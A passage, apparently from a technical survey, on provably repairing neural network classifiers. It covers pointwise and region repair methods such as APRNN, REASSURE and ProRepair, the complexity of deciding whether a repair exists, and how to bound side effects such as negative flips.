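| ViT-L/32 | 10,000 | Last-layer fine-tuning | 3.24 | 36.2 | 3,960 s |
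| ViT-L/32 | 10,000 | Combination | 0.74 | 37.8 | 3,576 s |
| ResNet152 | 2,000 | Linear program | 11.3 | 52.9 | 1,851 s |
| ResNet152 | 2,000 | Last-layer fine-tuning | 77.9 | 56.6 | 1,323 s |
| VGG19 | 2,000 | Linear program | 1.03 | 50.1 | 621 s |
| VGG19 | 2,000 | Last-layer fine-tuning | 56.0 | 52.9 | 4,784 s |

For ViT-L/32, the linear program corrected all 2,000 listed images, with a net drop of about five correctly classified images among the 50,000 in the validation set. DeiT, another vision transformer, gave similar results. Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers much better than convolutional networks, though they have no theoretical explanation. The comparison supports this clearly for ResNet152 but less clearly for VGG19, where the linear program also kept drawdown to about one point and only fine-tuning did serious damage.

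Repair generalisation can be misleading in this experiment because the images used to measure it all belong to the repaired classes. A network that favours those classes will score well even if it has learned nothing about fog. In an extreme case, the fine-tuned ResNet152 gained 56.6 points on the similar images, but its accuracy on the validation images fell from 78.3% to about 0.4%. The list covered four classes, which make up exactly 0.4% of the validation images, so the network had probably come to label almost everything as one of them.

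The linear program's low drawdown on ViT-L/32 rules out such a collapse there, but the drawdown is low partly because the repair changed the weights of only 4 of the 1,000 classes.

The reduced program loses much of its advantage when errors are spread over many classes, as they usually are on natural photographs. In a separate test with five foggy images from each of 400 classes, the linear program took 42 hours for ViT-L/32, even on a more powerful machine. Drawdown was still only 0.12 points, but repair generalisation fell to 5.4. Last-layer fine-tuning took 53 seconds and generalised twice as well, but its drawdown was 5.7 points.

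These experiments do not show how well the method works on confident errors in clear photographs. Heavy fog or snow can make an image hard for people too, and Nawas and colleagues do not report the confidence of the errors they repaired. Errors on foggy images also share a cause that a repair can address, which may not be true of errors on a collection like ImageNet-A.

### Later methods

*WARP* (2026) extends pointwise repair to transformers that classify text. The repair must correct a list of errors and preserve a list of correct predictions. The last layer has too few weights to meet these requirements for a long list, so the method changes the layer before it. If both layers have 768 inputs and there are two classes, the last layer has 1,536 weights, while the one before it has 589,824. A nonlinear function follows the changed layer, so a single linear program is not exact, and the method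 finds the change in several rounds.

*RepTran* (2026) searches for repairs to vision transformers that classify images, but it is not guaranteed to find one, even if one exists. It selects a limited number of weights and changes them using differential evolution, which combines candidate changes and keeps the better ones. The tests cover 18 groups of errors from two data sets, with separate images for repair and evaluation. A repair counts as successful only if it corrects the targeted errors without breaking existing correct predictions.

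Requirements can also apply to the reasons for a prediction. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) change ImageNet ResNets so that they provably meet conditions on Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to map which parts of an image contribute most to a class's logit. Such a condition could require the network to rely on the squirrel rather than the background, but it does not by itself make the label correct.

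A guarantee for a finite list of images covers only those images. After a repair, the classifier may provably label the squirrel photograph correctly, but the guarantee does not cover a copy with one slightly brighter pixel. This matters because the smallest repair often leaves a corrected image just across the boundary. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, and Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, therefore develop repairs that cover whole regions of inputs.

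## Repairing whole regions of images with a guarantee

After a pointwise repair, a near-copy of a corrected image can still get the old, wrong label. In the earlier two-feature example, the smallest repair gave the third image the right label with a gap of only −0.1. Before the repair, the image was 2.12 from the boundary in feature space, on the wrong side. With the new weights of (−0.24, 0.38), it is on the right side, but only 0.1/√(0.24² + 0.38²), or about 0.22, from the boundary. A change to the photograph that moves its features slightly more than 0.22 straight toward the boundary brings the error back.

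Region repair requires the right label y on a whole set R of images:

z_y(x) ≥ z_k(x) for every image x in R and every other class k.

R is often a box around an image. More generally, it is a polytope, the set of all weighted averages of a finite list of corner images. R contains infinitely many images, so the requirement consists of infinitely many inequalities, and running the network on each image to check them is impossible. The methods below differ mainly in how they replace these inequalities with a finite number.

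### Lines between two images

The simplest polytope is the line segment between two images, such as a clear digit and its foggy version. Inside one linear region, the logit gap changes at a constant rate along the segment. So if the correct class has the highest logit at two points in the same region, it also has the highest logit everywhere between them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used this in their experiment with foggy digits. The program SyReNN finds every point where the line crosses from one linear region to the next, and the repair then has to correct only the ends of the resulting segments. The repair can't move these crossing points, because the activation channel of a decoupled network keeps its original weights. The logits of a decoupled network can jump at a crossing, so each crossing needs the right label under the ReLU states of both neighbouring segments. This gave about 160 points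 per line.

The method also works on planes, where the segments become polygons and the repair has to correct their corners. In more dimensions, the pieces soon become too numerous to list.

### Making the network linear on a polytope

APRNN, a tool from Tao and colleagues, avoids listing linear regions by changing the weights so that the whole polytope falls inside a single one. It then corrects the network's outputs at the polytope's corners. The result is an ordinary network with the same layers as before.

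They show with a small network why correcting the corners is not enough by itself. The network has one input t and computes

0.5 × ReLU(−t) − 0.5 × ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(0.5t) − 0.5

One requirement is that the output stays between 0 and 0.4 for every t from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two end points gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.40 at those points, but 0.53 at t = 2. The output peaks there because the second ReLU switches on.

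APRNN first changes the second ReLU's input from t − 2 to 0.75t − 2.25, which moves the switch from t = 2 to t = 3. The output is now a straight line between t = 1.5 and t = 3. APRNN then changes the last layer so that the output is 0.1 at one end of this line and 0.4 at the other, which keeps every output in between within the limits too.

For a larger network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a reference point for the polytope, such as one of its corners, and record which ReLUs are on there.
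2. Require every ReLU to be in the same state at every corner. These requirements are linear inequalities if the repair changes the weights of only one layer, along with the constants of that layer and all later ones.
3. Solve a linear program for a small change that satisfies them. In a deep network, repeat this for a few layers at a time.
4. Once the network is linear on the polytope, require the right label at every corner and solve a final linear program.

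The proof that this is sufficient goes layer by layer. The input to a ReLU in the first layer is a weighted sum of pixels, so if it has the same sign at all corners, it has that sign throughout the polytope. The first layer therefore acts as a linear function on the polytope, which makes the inputs to the second layer's ReLUs linear too, and so on up to the logits.

Being linear on the polytope is a stricter condition than giving the right label there, so a repair may still exist when the linear program has no solution. A different reference point may lead to one.

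Tao and colleagues tested region repair on a nine-layer MNIST network. They took five foggy images of an "8" that the network misread and rotated each to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees. The seven versions of each image were the corners of a polytope, and the repaired network had to label everything in all five polytopes "8". Their method, APRNN, found such a network in 59 seconds. Accuracy on clear digits rose by 0.07 percentage points.

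The proof covers weighted averages of the seven pictures, which are mostly not rotated digits. For example, averaging the 0-degree and 10-degree pictures gives two faint, overlapping "8"s rather than one sharp "8" rotated by 5 degrees. However, the repair also helped with images outside the polytopes. On the same five digits rotated in one-degree steps, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 99.3%. On other foggy "8"s at the original seven angles, it rose from 36.5% to 97.5%. Both test sets contain only "8"s, so part of the gain could come from a new bias toward "8" in fog. The results on clear digits make a general bias toward "8" unlikely, but the repaired network was not tested on foggy digits other than "8".

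The decoupled method could not handle these polytopes directly, so Tao and colleagues gave it 3,187 linear regions sampled from triangles between the corners. This repair took over an hour and raised accuracy nearly as much, but the network still violated the requirement elsewhere in the polytopes.

APRNN can also do pointwise repair, because a single image is a polytope with one corner. In the test on 50 ImageNet-A photographs mentioned earlier, drawdown was 1.3 percentage points for ResNet152 and 0.7 for VGG19, and the repairs took 49 and 61 minutes, respectively.

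### Why free pixels are expensive

The polytopes in the rotation experiment lie in a space of 784 pixels but have only seven corners each, so they extend in at most six independent directions. A box with k free pixel values has 2^k corners, because each free value can be at either end of its range. That is 32 corners for five free values, 65,536 for sixteen, and about 10^236 for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

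Ma and colleagues report that APRNN's linear program for a box with 16 free values has over a billion coefficients. Solving it takes more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory.

A shape with fewer corners could enclose the box, but the repair would then have to cover a much larger region. For example, a shape with only 32 corners can enclose a box with 16 free pixels and a radius of 0.1. Each corner changes one pixel by 16 × 0.1 = 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white. The network would have to be linear, and give the same label, all the way out to these corners.

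Methods that work through linear regions one at a time are limited by the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

### Patching one linear region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a repair method that keeps all the existing weights. It adds an extra network, called a patch, that changes the output only inside a faulty linear region and in a thin strip around it.

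Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the output must stay between 0 and 2. In the region where both of the network's ReLUs are on, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3. Inside this region, a linear patch p is enough. One that works is p = −(5/7) × (x₁ + x₂ − 0.6):

| Corner of the region | Output before | Patch | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −0.29 | 1.71 |
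| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.64 | 0.86 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fu and Li give a simpler patch, −(x₁ + x₂)/2. It corrects the first corner but lowers the output at the last corner to −0.3, which violates their own requirement. This appears to be a mistake in the example, since the method they describe accounts for every corner.

REASSURE builds a patch in four steps:

1. Compute the linear region that contains the faulty input. Each ReLU contributes one linear inequality that says on which side of its switching point the input lies.
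2. Solve a linear program for the patch p that meets the requirement throughout the region and has the smallest possible maximum size there.
3. Build a support function g that equals 1 in the region and falls to 0 within a narrow strip outside it.
4. Add ReLU(p + K(g − 1)) − ReLU(−p + K(g − 1)) to the network's output, where K is at least as large as the patch ever gets.

Inside the region, g is 1, so the added term is ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the network's output is unchanged.

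We can do the second step without listing corners by combining the inequalities that bound the region. For example, adding three times x₁ ≤ 1 to x₂ ≤ 1 proves that 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. The linear program treats the multipliers, here 3 and 1, as additional unknowns, with one for each inequality. A linear region with many corners is then no longer a problem, but a box may still contain too many regions.

### What REASSURE guarantees

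The guarantees apply to ReLU networks with a bounded set of inputs. The required outputs must form a convex polytope, as they do when the logit of '8' must be at least as high as every other logit. The inputs must consist of whole linear regions.

Soundness means that the repaired network meets the requirement at every point of the repaired region. Completeness means that a patch exists for any faulty region. Such a patch exists because the network is linear in that region, so a linear patch can cancel the network's output and replace it with any constant output that the requirement allows.

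The limited-side-effect theorem states that if the support function falls steeply enough, linear regions that don't touch the repaired one keep exactly their old outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the requirement before the repair still meet it.

For image classifiers, the last part of the guarantee covers only neighbouring regions that already met the same requirement, so a repair to "8" protects only those that the network already labelled "8". Suppose the network labels both the faulty region and its neighbour "3", and the neighbour really does contain "3"s. After the repair, "8" must have the highest logit right up to the shared border. The patched network is continuous, so if "8" leads clearly at the border, a strip of inputs just beyond it must also change from "3" to "8". A steeper support function makes this strip thinner but can't remove it.

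Tao and colleagues point out two further problems when there are several requirements. If two listed images lie in the same linear region and their requirements conflict, the tool returns an incorrect network instead of reporting that it can't repair both. If two neighbouring faulty regions have different requirements, the outputs on their common border may violate both. Neither problem affects the soundness of a repair to one region, but a list of misclassified images usually contains several classes, and therefore several requirements.

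In their tests on 100 foggy digits, REASSURE had zero drawdown but also zero repair generalisation on all three networks. Linear regions are small compared with the changes to an image that people ignore. The earlier experiment had about 160 points per line, which means that a digit passes through at least about 80 linear regions as the fog thickens, so a patch for one region does little for the same digit in slightly thicker fog.

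The patches are also large. The smallest of the three networks has 89,610 weights and constants, and each patched region adds another 164,851. Patching 500 regions in the nine-layer network increased its weights and constants from about 150,000 to 318 million. A graphics processor then needed a minute to classify one image.

### Moving features into a safe box

ProRepair, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses a verifier instead of requiring the network to be linear. It splits the network into an early part, which computes features, and a late part, which turns them into logits. The late part stays fixed, so the set of features that leads to each label doesn't change. ProRepair trains the early part to move a misclassified image's features into the set for the correct label.

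Computing that whole set, called a preimage, is intractable for most networks. ProRepair looks for a small box inside it:

1. Place a box around the image's current features, usually with a radius of 0.1.
2. Use a verifier to compute linear lower bounds on the right class's lead over its rivals throughout the box.
3. If all the lower bounds are at least zero, stop, because every list of features in the box gives the right label.
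4. Otherwise, move the centre of the box to the point where the bounds are most favourable, and return to step 2.

Suppose the right class leads its only rival by 2 − φ₁ − φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the image's features. The features start at (2, 1), so the right class trails by 1. Each step lowers both features of the centre by 0.1. After six steps the centre is at (1.4, 0.4), where the right class leads by 0.2. At the worst corner of the box, (1.5, 0.5), the lead is exactly zero, so the search stops.

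Training then adjusts the early part to move the image's features closer to the centre of the box. The label is guaranteed to be right once the features' Euclidean distance to the centre is no more than the box's radius. Training is not guaranteed to bring them that close, and if the label is still wrong after a set number of rounds, ProRepair reports a failure.

This approach did well in pointwise tests. Ma and colleagues repaired one MNIST network on 100 images for each of 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and stripes. The table gives the average results in percentage points. Drawdown is based on accuracy on clear digits, and repair generalisation on accuracy on other corrupted digits.

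| Method | Drawdown | Repair generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 0.7 | 12.8 |
| APRNN | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Decoupled network | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the late layers. They believe that changing these layers distorts the sets of features that belong to each class, and that ProRepair leaves those sets unchanged. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because ProRepair also differs from the other two methods in using gradient training instead of linear programs.

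### Splitting a region until the proof succeeds

For a region repair, ProRepair alternates between correcting single points and trying to prove the whole region:

1. Compute linear bounds on the full network over the region, and use them to find the input where the requirement seems to fail most badly.
2. Run the network on this input. If the label is wrong, correct it with the pointwise method.
3. Compute the bounds again. If they prove the requirement everywhere, return the repaired network.
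4. Otherwise, split each unproved region in two and repeat.

Correcting the worst point tends to correct its neighbours too, because the network's output changes continuously. Splitting tightens the bounds, which makes it easier to find real errors and to prove that none are left.

A region with many free pixels can be split in many ways, so the choice of split matters. ProRepair multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its slopes in the bounds and splits the input with the highest product. For example, if one pixel can vary by 0.02 with a slope of 5 and another by 0.1 with a slope of 0.5, the products are 0.10 and 0.05, so ProRepair splits the first pixel even though its range is narrower.

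The method is sound because it returns a network only after verifying every piece of the region. It is not complete, because it stops without returning a network when the number of pieces exceeds a limit (10,000 in the experiments) or when the pointwise step fails.

### Results on images

Each image experiment starts with misclassified training images, and the repaired classifier must give the right label throughout a box around each one. Ma and colleagues let only the first k non-zero values of the image vary. The table shows repairs of one box at a time. GTSRB is a collection of traffic sign photographs.

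| Images | Free values | Radius | APRNN: repaired | ProRepair: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 0.1 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GTSRB | 10 | 2/255 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 3,072 | 2/255 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 3,072 | 2/255 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 of 3,072 | 2/255 | not tested | 48 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 160 of 3,072 | 2/255 | not tested | 41 of 50 |
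| MNIST | 784 of 784 | 0.001 | not tested | 49 of 50 |

With 16 free values on MNIST, APRNN took over 12,000 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by as much as 20.1 percentage points, while ProRepair took less than a second and had little effect on accuracy. With up to ten free values, ProRepair lowered accuracy by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on GTSRB, and each repair took at most three seconds. When repairing 20 CIFAR-10 boxes at once, APRNN failed in every attempt with six free values, while ProRepair succeeded even with ten.

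The boxes are still small. Even 160 free values are only about 5% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a change of 2/255 is barely visible. The box in the last row covers every pixel, but its radius is less than 1/255 (about 0.004), the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The original is therefore the only image in the box that such a file can store.

The failures at 140 and 160 values depend on the verifier as well as the network. At 160 values, ProRepair succeeded in 41 of 50 cases with its usual verifier, in 34 with a less precise one, and in none with interval bound propagation. A better verifier may therefore let the method handle more free pixels without any change to the repair.

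Ma and colleagues do not report repair generalisation for these region repairs. They also don't say how confident the original errors were.

### The 36 repairs that are not images

In its most prominent result, ProRepair repaired all 36 cases of a safety violation, while APRNN, the best earlier method, repaired 8. Each case is a network from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. These networks take five numbers as input rather than images: the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The safety requirement covers every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

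This problem has only five inputs, whereas a photograph has thousands. A box in five dimensions has 32 corners, so the number of corners is less of a difficulty than the size of the region. APRNN has to cut the region into pieces on which the network can be made linear.

The count of 8 depends partly on how finely the region is cut. Ma and colleagues gave APRNN more than 500 pieces and report that it failed on network N2,9. Tao and colleagues had earlier cut the input space into 27,600 pieces and used APRNN to repair the same network for five safety requirements at once, in 102 seconds. ProRepair makes its own cuts. It needed only 22 to 445 pieces per network, and each repair took 1 to 21 seconds.

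The training and test data for these networks are not public, so Ma and colleagues could not measure drawdown on them. The 36 successful repairs guarantee the required behaviour, but their success doesn't show how they affected the networks' other advice.

### Bounds with the weights as unknowns

A verifier normally computes bounds for fixed weights. In parametric linear relaxation, Tao and Thakur instead treat the new weights as unknowns and express the bounds in terms of them. A linear program can then choose weights for which the bounds prove the requirement.

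A simplified example shows how this avoids checking every corner. Suppose a ReLU receives w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and each input lies between 0 and 1. The largest value of w₁x₁ is whichever is larger of 0 and w₁. We introduce an unknown m₁ with m₁ ≥ 0 and m₁ ≥ w₁, and define m₂ the same way for w₂. The ReLU's output then can't exceed any number u that satisfies u ≥ 0 and u ≥ m₁ + m₂ + b. All these conditions are linear in the unknowns. With k inputs, we need 2k conditions on the m's instead of one condition for each of the 2^k corners.

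If the right class leads by 1.5 minus this ReLU's output, we only need to add the constraint u ≤ 1.5. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0, the output can reach 2, so the lead can fall to −0.5. Lowering b to −0.5 is enough to correct this.

The bounds are loose, so the linear program may reject weights that meet the requirement, and the looseness tends to grow with the number of layers. Tao and Thakur applied their method to local robustness in CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers, which have far more inputs than corner-based repair can handle.

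*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents PatchPro, which combines bounds with patches. PatchPro trains patch modules for boxes around given images and uses a verifier during training to check whether each box is safe. The proof covers these boxes. For a new image, a heuristic chooses a patch based on those trained for earlier images. The patch may help, but the new image and its surroundings have no guarantee unless someone runs the verifier on them too.

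### How hard it is to decide whether a repair exists

When a tool fails to repair a network, either the tool was too weak or no repair exists. In September 2026, Wurm classified how difficult it is to decide whether a repair exists. The problem specifies a network, a region of inputs, a set of allowed outputs and a maximum number of weights that may change. A repair exists if changing at most that many weights can give every input in the region an allowed output.

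Repairing a region is difficult because it requires finding a single set of weights that works for every input in the region. Unlike a solution to a large sudoku or many other hard puzzles, a proposed repair is also hard to check, because checking it means proving that the region contains no counterexample, which is the verification problem.

Wurm proves that the problem lies in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ if each weight can take only finitely many values, as when a computer stores each weight in a few bits. A program could in principle try every combination of values and verify each one, but ten adjustable weights with 256 possible values each would already require about 10^24 verifications.

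If the weights can be any real numbers, there is no finite list to try. The unknown weights also multiply one another and the unknown inputs, so the conditions are no longer linear. Wurm places this version of the problem in the class ∃∀ℝ, which contains questions of the form "are there real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold?"

Both results are upper bounds, so the problem is no harder than the hardest problems in its class. Wurm conjectures that it is also as hard as those problems, a property called completeness. A weaker lower bound follows from the definition. If no weights may change, the question becomes ordinary verification, so deciding whether a repair exists is at least as hard as verification in the worst case.

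Repairs can still take only a second because the classification concerns the worst case and the tools solve an easier problem. APRNN searches only among networks that are linear on the polytope, and ProRepair can stop without an answer, so a repair may exist even when either tool fails.

Wurm also concludes that an engineer who needs the guarantee has to verify the network again after its weights are rounded. Many tools search among real-valued weights and then round the result to values that the computer can store. Rounding changes the network, so a proof for the original weights does not automatically apply to the rounded ones.

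## Whether a repair can be guaranteed to spare other images

A provable repair fixes the labels of chosen images or regions. Most repair programs protect other images only by keeping the change to the weights small. This protection is limited because changing a single weight can alter the network's output everywhere, as Fu and Li point out. For instance, the decoupled repairs of clear photographs lowered accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points, even with the best choice of layer.

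Whether an engineer can rule out such harm depends on what "no harm" means. The table shows three possible promises.

| Promise | How to establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every image on a finite list keeps its label | Run the repaired network on the list | All images that are not on the list |
| No output changes outside a stated region | Mathematical proof | Images inside the region |
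| New errors on future images are rare | Test the repaired network on fresh images | Which images the new errors affect |

### Keeping the labels of listed images

To protect an image, an engineer adds it to the repair's list of requirements. The decoupled method of Sotoudeh and Thakur then either finds a change to the chosen layer that meets every requirement or proves that none exists. There may be none, as in the earlier example of an image halfway between two protected ones in feature space. Each added requirement can only rule out changes, so the smallest repair either stays the same size or gets larger.

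A repaired network's accuracy on a protected list may reveal little about its accuracy on other inputs. In one test, *WARP*, the repair method for text classifiers, corrected a two-class sentiment classifier's errors on 108 sentences while protecting 800 customer reviews. The repaired network classified all 908 correctly, but it misclassified 8.6% (about 172) of 2,000 other reviews from the same collection, all of which the network had classified correctly before the repair.

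The next table shows the effect of the list's length. The last column gives the accuracy on other sentences altered by the same kinds of attack, which was 20.9% before the repair.

| Protected reviews | New errors among 2,000 other reviews | Accuracy on similar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 20.2% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 8.6% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 4.2% | 64.3% |

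The repair without a protected list (first row) apparently reversed almost all of the original network's labels. Reversing every label would score 79.1% on the attacks but get all 2,000 reviews wrong, so the repair looks successful only if we read the last column alone.

Longer lists reduced the damage but also made the repair less useful on similar errors. Another test allowed only the simplest kind of change to the layer, and the solver found no solution.

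### Leaving everything outside a region unchanged

REASSURE, Fu and Li's patching method, gives a much stronger guarantee. If its patch is steep enough, the network's outputs stay exactly the same in linear regions that do not touch the repaired one.

In their MNIST experiment, they repaired 100 misclassified test images, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. If they used the usual 10,000 test images, the repaired images alone account for the gain, and the network's other 100 or so errors apparently remained. A decoupled repair of the same number of errors lowered accuracy to 96.1%, so, on the same assumption, it must have introduced about 290 new ones.

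Fu and Li suggest building the patch in feature space so that it can also correct similar errors. The patch then affects images whose features resemble those of the repaired image, even if their pixels differ. However, they note that the patch is no longer guaranteed to be local in image space. When they repaired 50 difficult photographs this way on a network with ten ImageNet classes, accuracy on validation images fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. With a decoupled repair of the last layer, it fell to 68.9%. They did not report whether the patch corrected similar photographs.

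### Whether locality and generalisation must conflict

Sparing other images conflicts with correcting more errors, partly by definition. If a repair changes nothing outside a region, every error outside it remains. To correct more errors, the engineer has to choose a larger region.

No theorem requires the repaired region to be small. In principle, it could contain every misclassified image and no others, in which case a repair that gave the right label throughout it would correct every error and harm nothing. But nobody can describe such a region, because that would require a formula for properties like "looks like an 8", which nobody can write.

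If two photographs have identical features, a repair that changes only the last layer must give them the same label, even if they show different objects. Correcting one can therefore mislabel the other. Only a change to an earlier layer can separate them.

More generally, no repair program's changes to unlabelled images can be guaranteed harmless without an assumption about what those images show. Suppose a program uses only the old network and a list of labelled images, and it changes the label of an unlabelled image from "3" to "8". Its inputs are compatible with the image being either digit, so it would make the same change whichever digit the image shows. The change corrects an error if the image is an "8" and creates one if it is a "3".

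Region repair assumes that every image in a box around a labelled "8" is also an "8". A larger box extends the repair to more images but makes this assumption more likely to be false.

Despite the limit on guarantees, a repair can generalise with little net harm. The last-layer repair of the vision transformer ViT-L/32 raised accuracy on similar images by 43.8 percentage points and left validation accuracy almost unchanged. However, the engineer needs labelled test images to find out whether a repair has generalised with little net harm.

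### Proving that two versions agree

An engineer can also repair the network first and then ask a verifier where the old and new versions agree. This is called differential verification. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) does it for two networks with the same layers by tracking the difference between them. If h and h′ are the inputs to a layer in the old and new networks, and W and W′ are the weights, the difference after the layer's weighted sums is

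W′h′ − Wh = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h

Both terms are small if the networks are similar. Suppose the old network computes 2t and the new one 2.1t, for t between 0 and 10. Bounding each output separately gives ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 21, which only limit the difference to between −20 and 21. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.1t, which lies between 0 and 1.

If a repair changes no logit by more than ε in a region, every image there whose top logit exceeds the next highest by more than 2ε keeps its label, because the top logit can fall by at most ε and any other can rise by at most ε. With two classes and ε = 0.5, this covers every prediction in the region with confidence above about 73%.

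In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) seek to prove that the new network agrees with the old one wherever the old one's confidence exceeds a threshold. Such a proof can cover large parts of the input space instead of small boxes around known images. Their main application is pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller.

A guarantee that a repaired network will keep the old network's confident predictions is poorly suited to repairing confident errors. If the old network mislabels an image at 98% confidence, correcting that label violates any guarantee that covers all predictions at that level. The engineer would have to exclude a region around the image. The guarantee would still preserve every confident error outside that region, because it requires only that the two networks agree, not that either is right.

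When a repair changes only the last layer, we can describe exactly which points in feature space change label. In the earlier example with two features, the smallest repair changes the label from "a" to "b" whenever the second feature is less than about 0.63 times the first, provided both are non-negative. People still have to judge which of the relabeled images really are "b".

### What a test on fresh images can prove

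Nobody can prove that a repair will leave accuracy on future images unchanged, because nobody has a formula for those images or their correct labels. Testing instead gives a statistical bound on the change in accuracy.

Suppose an engineer collects 10,000 fresh images that the old network classified correctly, and the repaired network also gets them all right. If the true rate of new errors among such images is q, the chance of this result is

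(1 − q)^10,000

At q = 0.03%, the chance of finding no new error in 10,000 images is about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of new errors is below about 0.03%. For n images without a new error, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. One new error among the 10,000 would raise the limit from 0.03% to 0.047%, and five would raise it to 0.105%.

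A rate of 0.03% allows 300 new errors per million images. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million fresh images. The limit also applies only to the average rate over all images. A class that makes up 1% of the test has only about 100 images, so the limit for that class is about 3%.

Much of this testing needs no human labels. An image whose predicted label stays the same can't be a new error, so the engineer can run both versions of the classifier on unlabelled images and have people check only the images that the two versions label differently.

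The images must be fresh, meaning that they played no part in making or choosing the repair. The 800 protected reviews in the *WARP* experiment were not fresh. The formula would give a limit of about 0.37% for them, but the observed rate on other reviews was 8.6%. Using the test images to choose the best of several repairs also weakens the result. With ten candidates, a simple correction raises the limit from 0.03% to about 0.053%.

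The bound also assumes that the test images are independent draws from the same source as future images. Ten thousand frames from a few videos contain much less information than 10,000 separate photographs. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the old test no longer supports the bound.

### Negative flips

In research on model updates, a negative flip is an image that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate has two definitions. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of inputs, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number that the old version got right. If the old version was right on 9,000 of 10,000 images and 90 of those become errors, the rate is 0.9% by the first definition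 and 1% by the second. The 0.03% bound above uses the second definition.

Drawdown, the net rise in error rate, can be much smaller than the share of negative flips, which are images that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, compared a network trained on some of ImageNet's classes with a new version trained on all of them. On images from the original classes, the error rate rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, a drawdown of 2.85 percentage points. Negative flips made up 9.15% of these images, but the new version offset most of them by correcting the old version's errors on another 6.30%.

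Ricci and colleagues attribute many of these flips to shrinking logit margins. Adding classes leaves less room for each one, so a slight shift of the boundaries can change a label that it would not have changed before. They note that high-confidence predictions can also flip, for example because of spurious correlations.

Their remedy adds a constant to the logits of the new classes during training, so the logits of the old classes must exceed them by more to keep the loss low. Removing the constant after training leaves the old classes with larger margins. The network also learns to imitate the correct predictions of two other networks, the old version and one trained separately on all classes. In the variant with the fewest flips, the error rate on the original classes was 25.46%, slightly lower than the old version's. Yet 6.02% of the images were negative flips, about one in twelve of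 those the old version had classified correctly.

*MUSCLE* (2024) reports a related pattern in language models, where updates that improved performance less tended to cause more negative flips. A nearly unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that individual predictions stayed the same.

One way to prevent negative flips is to constrain their rate. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues required the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit, but relaxed this requirement into an extra term in the training loss. That term encourages the network to keep its correct predictions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

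Other methods keep the old network and combine its predictions with the new one's, which can undo a repair. Suppose the old network labels an "8" as a "3" with 98% confidence, and the repaired network labels it "8" with 52%. If these are the only two classes, averaging the probabilities gives "3" a confidence of 73%, so the error returns. Repairs of confident errors are especially easy to undo this way, because the smallest repair leaves the image just across the boundary.

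### A comparison of sixteen fixing methods

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on side effects. It compares 16 methods on five image collections, from MNIST to ImageNet. Six retrain or fine-tune the whole network, usually with added or specially selected images. Two, including REASSURE, target particular layers. The other eight look for the neurons or weights responsible for errors and adjust those.

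Earlier studies sometimes used test images to make or choose a repair. You et al. kept separate images for repair, for choosing the best version and for the final test, and ran each method three times.

| Methods | Errors corrected, share of all errors | Negative flips, share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Layers | 5.99% | 0.94% |

I-REPAIR, a method that adjusts selected weights, corrected 19.59% of the original network's errors on CIFAR-10, but it also misclassified 7.36% of all test images that the network had originally classified correctly (negative flips). The side effects look smaller than they are because the first percentage is a share of the errors and the second is a share of all test images. The original network misclassified 13.78% of the 5,000 test images, or 689, so the repair corrected about 135 images and caused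 about 368 new errors.

More cautious methods caused fewer new errors but also corrected fewer existing ones. On ImageNet, a search method called Arachne corrected about 24 of some 7,000 errors and caused about 28 new ones among 25,000 test images. Another search method, GenMuNN, caused no new errors on four of the five collections but corrected none there either.

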